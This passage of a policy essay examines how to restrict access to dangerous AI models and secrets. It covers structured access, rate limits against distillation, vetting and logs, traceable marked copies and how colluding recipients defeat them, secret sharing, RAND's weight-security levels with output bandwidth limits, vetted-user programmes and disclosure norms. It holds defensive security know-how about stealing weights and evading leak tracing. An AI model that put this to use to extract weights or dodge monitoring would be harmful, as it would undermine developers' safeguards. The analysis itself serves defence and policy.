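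Structured access prevents users from leaking the model, because they never have a copy of it. It does not prevent theft from the developer's own computers, the use of borrowed passwords, or distillation. Limiting the number of questions each account can ask can slow distillation. At 1,000 questions a day, one account would need more than two years to collect the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller model, but 100 accounts would need only eight days. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the developer checks who opens accounts.

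Some users need their own copy of the model. A self-driving car, for example, cannot rely on an internet connection. Developers can encrypt the weights so that they work only with a secret key, or train the model so that small changes ruin it. Shevlane calls such protection an uphill struggle because the user controls the computer.

The same idea can work for other kinds of secret. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of the shapes of coronavirus proteins without giving them the model itself. In principle, a flu laboratory could send a virus sequence to a central service and learn whether it contained a worrying mutation, without seeing the full list of such mutations. The service would have to limit questions here too, or somebody could work out the list by submitting thousands of slightly different sequences.

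### Vetting, logs and withdrawal

Background checks are meant to keep out people who would leak on purpose. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants would do so and that the checks catch eight of them. That leaves two, the same number one would expect among 200 applicants chosen at random. Good vetting can therefore reduce deliberate leaks as much as excluding 800 applicants at random would, while keeping nearly all the honest defenders. It does much less to prevent leaks caused by carelessness.

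Even real checks can fail badly. British security officers cleared the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs for secret work. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity. He had passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4 caught him because the laptop it sent him began loading malicious software, and its staff cut the machine off within about half an hour of the first alert.

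In that case, monitoring worked after vetting had failed. Logs can also identify a leaker, though often too late to prevent the leak. In 2017 Reality Winner sent *The Intercept*, a news website, a classified report on Russian hacking. The NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report, and that Winner, one of the six, had been in touch with the website from her work computer. The FBI arrested her before the article appeared, but *The Intercept* already had the report and published it.

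Withdrawing access works for a running service, but only once somebody notices the intruder, as the Mythos breach showed.

### Marked copies and divided secrets

A holder who has to give out copies can mark them so that a leak can be traced to its recipient, for example by varying small details, such as the wording of a sentence, and recording who received which version. Ten places with two possible wordings each are enough for 1,024 different copies. Film studios mark the copies they send to awards voters in a similar way. In 2004 the American film academy expelled the actor Carmine Caridi after films sent to him turned up online.

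Marks that identify each recipient's copy mainly deter people who fear getting caught. They do little against a spy, because a foreign intelligence service will not publish its copy for the holder to inspect. A leaker can also avoid the marks by describing the method in other words. If each copy has ten marks, two recipients who compare theirs will find about five differences. By mixing the two versions, they can make 32 copies, only two of which point to either of them. Cryptographers have designed longer sets of marks that still work when a limited number of recipients conspire.

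Dividing a secret can prevent a leak rather than just trace it. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to do this in which any chosen number of people can recover the secret together, while a smaller group learns nothing. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The holder draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, and gives each person one point on the line. Any two people can redraw the line and read off the 7. A single point fits a line through any number at all, so it reveals nothing. (The real method uses a special arithmetic to make this exactly true.)

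By using curves instead of lines, the holder can split the secret among five people so that any three parts recover it. If each person has a 5% chance of losing their part to outsiders in a year, independently of the others, the chance that outsiders get at least three parts that year is about 0.12%.

Dividing a key among several people works well for a rarely used key, such as one that unlocks an encrypted file of dangerous sequences. But once three people have combined their parts and opened the file, each of them can copy or remember its contents. Division therefore protects a stored secret much better than one that defenders work with every day.

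### RAND's five security levels

When users have no copies of a model's weights, the developer's computers and staff become the main targets. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and described five levels of protection for weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
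|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs, more than a password to sign in |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every sensitive action |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
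| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters |

The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. Two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days to leave through a connection limited to one megabyte a second, while the same connection could carry more than 100 long written answers every second. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

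The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting it to the low tens of people, while others thought so small a number was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that better software can ease this disagreement, because an employee who can run experiments on the weights but not copy them adds much less to the risk of a leak.

According to RAND, Level 5 was "currently not possible" in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also reports that the industry's best practices fall short of it. A few of the experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

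AI companies appear to be well below that level. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below level 3. The rating comes from unnamed sources, but it fits the estimate of about level 3 for leading AI companies in the spring 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

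If the rating is right, limiting Mythos to about 50 organisations kept it from criminals far more reliably than from foreign intelligence services. A capable state could try to steal the weights from Anthropic no matter how few partners it had. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) concludes that the US government should take responsibility for these companies' security. This makes sense against an adversary no company can match, though a government that protects the models will probably also want more say over who uses them.

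Guarding the weights also leaves a company's know-how exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques that make models better, which someone can pass on in a brief conversation or pick up by glancing at a screen. Limiting outgoing data doesn't stop an engineer from sharing what they remember. The study identifies 44 ways to steal such insights and proposes another set of five protection levels. According to RAND, most leading developers may already take the measures at the lower levels.

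### Programmes for vetted users

AI companies now run programmes that give approved users abilities withheld from everyone else. Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing, and by June 2026 it had let around 200 organisations use Mythos to look for flaws. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber takes applications from individuals, who prove their identity, and from companies on behalf of their security teams. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

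*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two models that OpenAI offers these users. GPT-5.4-Cyber, announced in April, has extra training in cybersecurity and fewer restrictions than the public version. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which followed three weeks later, refuses fewer security requests than the public GPT-5.5, but OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. A dishonest member would therefore mostly gain a model that refuses less, whereas a dishonest user of Mythos in April gained abilities that no public model had. This is a good reason for OpenAI to admit more people than Anthropic did.

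Similar programmes exist for biology. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a special access programme for life science institutions working in fields such as defence against biological weapons. OpenAI considers each applicant's intended use and its safety and security controls. Approved users can get detailed answers that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, but the model is still supposed to refuse to help with weapons. OpenAI did not say how many institutions it would admit.

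In the best-known failure, outsiders used Mythos through a contractor, which vetting the partners could not prevent. The programmes also create new targets for theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists permissive models, and the versions without safeguards that staff use for testing, among those that need stronger protection than a company's public models. A thief who took the weights of such a model would not have to remove its refusals.

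### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sees restriction only as a way to gain time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that the danger is real but thinks such a policy cannot last.

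Toner's reason is that the best model keeps getting more expensive to train, while any given level of ability gets cheaper. If a dangerous ability costs $100 million today and the price falls tenfold each year, it will cost $100,000 in three years. A government that wanted to keep it from everyone would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

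Toner calls the period before an ability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee the ability, which may be before any model has it. Society can therefore lengthen the buffer by forecasting better as well as by delaying release. She suggests ways to use the time, while stressing that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Governments could prepare for cyberattacks by helping power and water companies improve their security and by planning for recovery from a major attack. They could prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

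Anthropic's head start of about three weeks in the Mythos release was too short for most organisations to install patches. Forecasting matters because an earlier warning would have given them more time to prepare. Companies can't patch flaws that haven't been found, but they can replace unsupported software, turn on automatic updates and pay overworked maintainers beforehand. Without that preparation, a restricted release mostly adds to the number of known flaws.

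Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or several dangers arrive together. Restricting new models also wouldn't help if someone found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She does not apply the argument to the risk that AI systems themselves escape human control.

The case for adaptation is weaker in biology than in software. *Closing the AI Security Gap* considers a sudden jump in biological abilities plausible within six to twelve months, and notes that detection and countermeasures take longer to expand in biology. A one-year buffer does little to help a vaccine programme that needs five years. This is close to the no-defence case in the exposure model.

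Setting a date for wider release gives defenders a deadline and limits how long a secret has to last. The Linux distributors' list does this with its 14-day maximum. But the date can arrive before the repair is ready, as it might have with the PHP flaw if the team had set one in 2024. Waiting until a condition is met, such as a treatment becoming available, avoids that problem but can keep a result secret for years. A holder can combine the two by setting a date when the restriction ends unless someone shows that a specific piece of work needs more time.

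### A disclosure ladder for AI safety research

Researchers who study the safety of AI have to decide how much to publish about the weaknesses they find. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure:

- **L0:** the code, data and results are public, as far as the law allows.
- **L1:** the work is public except for dangerous details, such as prompts, weights or descriptions of attacks.
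- **L2:** approved outsiders receive the sensitive material so that they can check or attack the result.
- **L3:** the researchers announce the restriction and its reasons now, and release the material once the risk has fallen.

The aim is to publish the evidence for a claim even when the dangerous ability has to stay private. Navaie compares this with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug.

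L1 limits what is released, L2 limits who receives it and L3 limits when. Whittlestone and Ovadya separated the same three choices. A team could sensibly use all three for one result by publishing a shortened paper, giving the rest to a few outside testers and promising full release in a year. Unlike Solaiman's six levels of model release, then, these levels do not form a scale from open to secret.

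The procedure for choosing a level is the more original part. A committee that includes an independent reviewer has to record who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether partial release would help, which level applies and when to revisit the decision. A public log names the committee's members and the type of material they are withholding. Anyone can appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members must be new.

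This would have answered several of the questions that caused the H5N1 channel to fail. But the public log is incompatible with near-total secrecy, because it reveals that there is something to find. That hardly matters for most safety research, but it could be dangerous when the secret is a weakness in widely used software, since a rumour about PHP was enough to start people searching.

### Fairness, scrutiny and restrictions that never end

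Critics object that vetting favours large firms and rich countries. A multinational company can easily prove who it is and what it protects, while a volunteer who maintains a small program may struggle to. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI.

Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could decide who gets access instead of the developer, perhaps through a central organisation that hosts models from many laboratories. He also doubts that open release spreads power evenly. Everyone can use the technology, but they have no say in how others use it. Some tools also mainly help people who are already powerful; for example, the police would still make the arrests if handcuffs became widely available.

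These are good answers to a worry about power, but they don't help a hospital in a poor country that faces attacks and has no access to the best defensive tools. Such a hospital benefits from a restricted release only if the protection reaches it. For example, a Firefox patch reaches users everywhere, but a ministry's custom software gets no such help unless someone with access to the tools examines it.

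Restricting a model also makes outside scrutiny harder, because more of its use happens out of public view. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send their testing software to the developer, who would run it on the private model and return the results. The researchers would have to trust the developer to run the test honestly, which they would not need to do if they had their own copy of the model.

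Publishing a result does not guarantee that anyone will check it, however. Navaie examined ten published papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%. Still, five outside testers who have agreed to examine a restricted result may check it more thoroughly than thousands of people who could read it but have no reason to check it.

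Some critics suspect that companies use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that the decision was either futile or a way to attract publicity. OpenAI later offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, partly for commercial reasons, as Shevlane acknowledges. But a company can profit from a justified restriction, so a commercial motive alone is weak evidence that the safety concern is an excuse. The company's choice of who gets access is better evidence. Anthropic gave access to Mythos to Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI. A company that wanted only to protect its business would have had little reason to do that.

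Whittlestone and Ovadya think that established procedures could stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep research to themselves. Navaie's committee is one such procedure, but for less important claims, a company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the company judges that the relevant knowledge is proprietary.

The remaining objection is that temporary restrictions tend to become permanent. Shapiro and Siegel found that officials fear blame, which gives them little reason to end a restriction. Navaie requires a review date and lets anyone challenge a restriction that continues past it, but outsiders must still argue against a secret they have not seen. It would be fairer to end the restriction automatically unless the holder justified renewing it. American rules have worked roughly like this since 1995 for most historically important classified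 documents, which become public after 25 years unless an exemption applies. These rules require the people who know the secret to justify keeping it longer, though they do not cover nuclear weapon designs, and 25 years is far longer than anyone needs to patch software.
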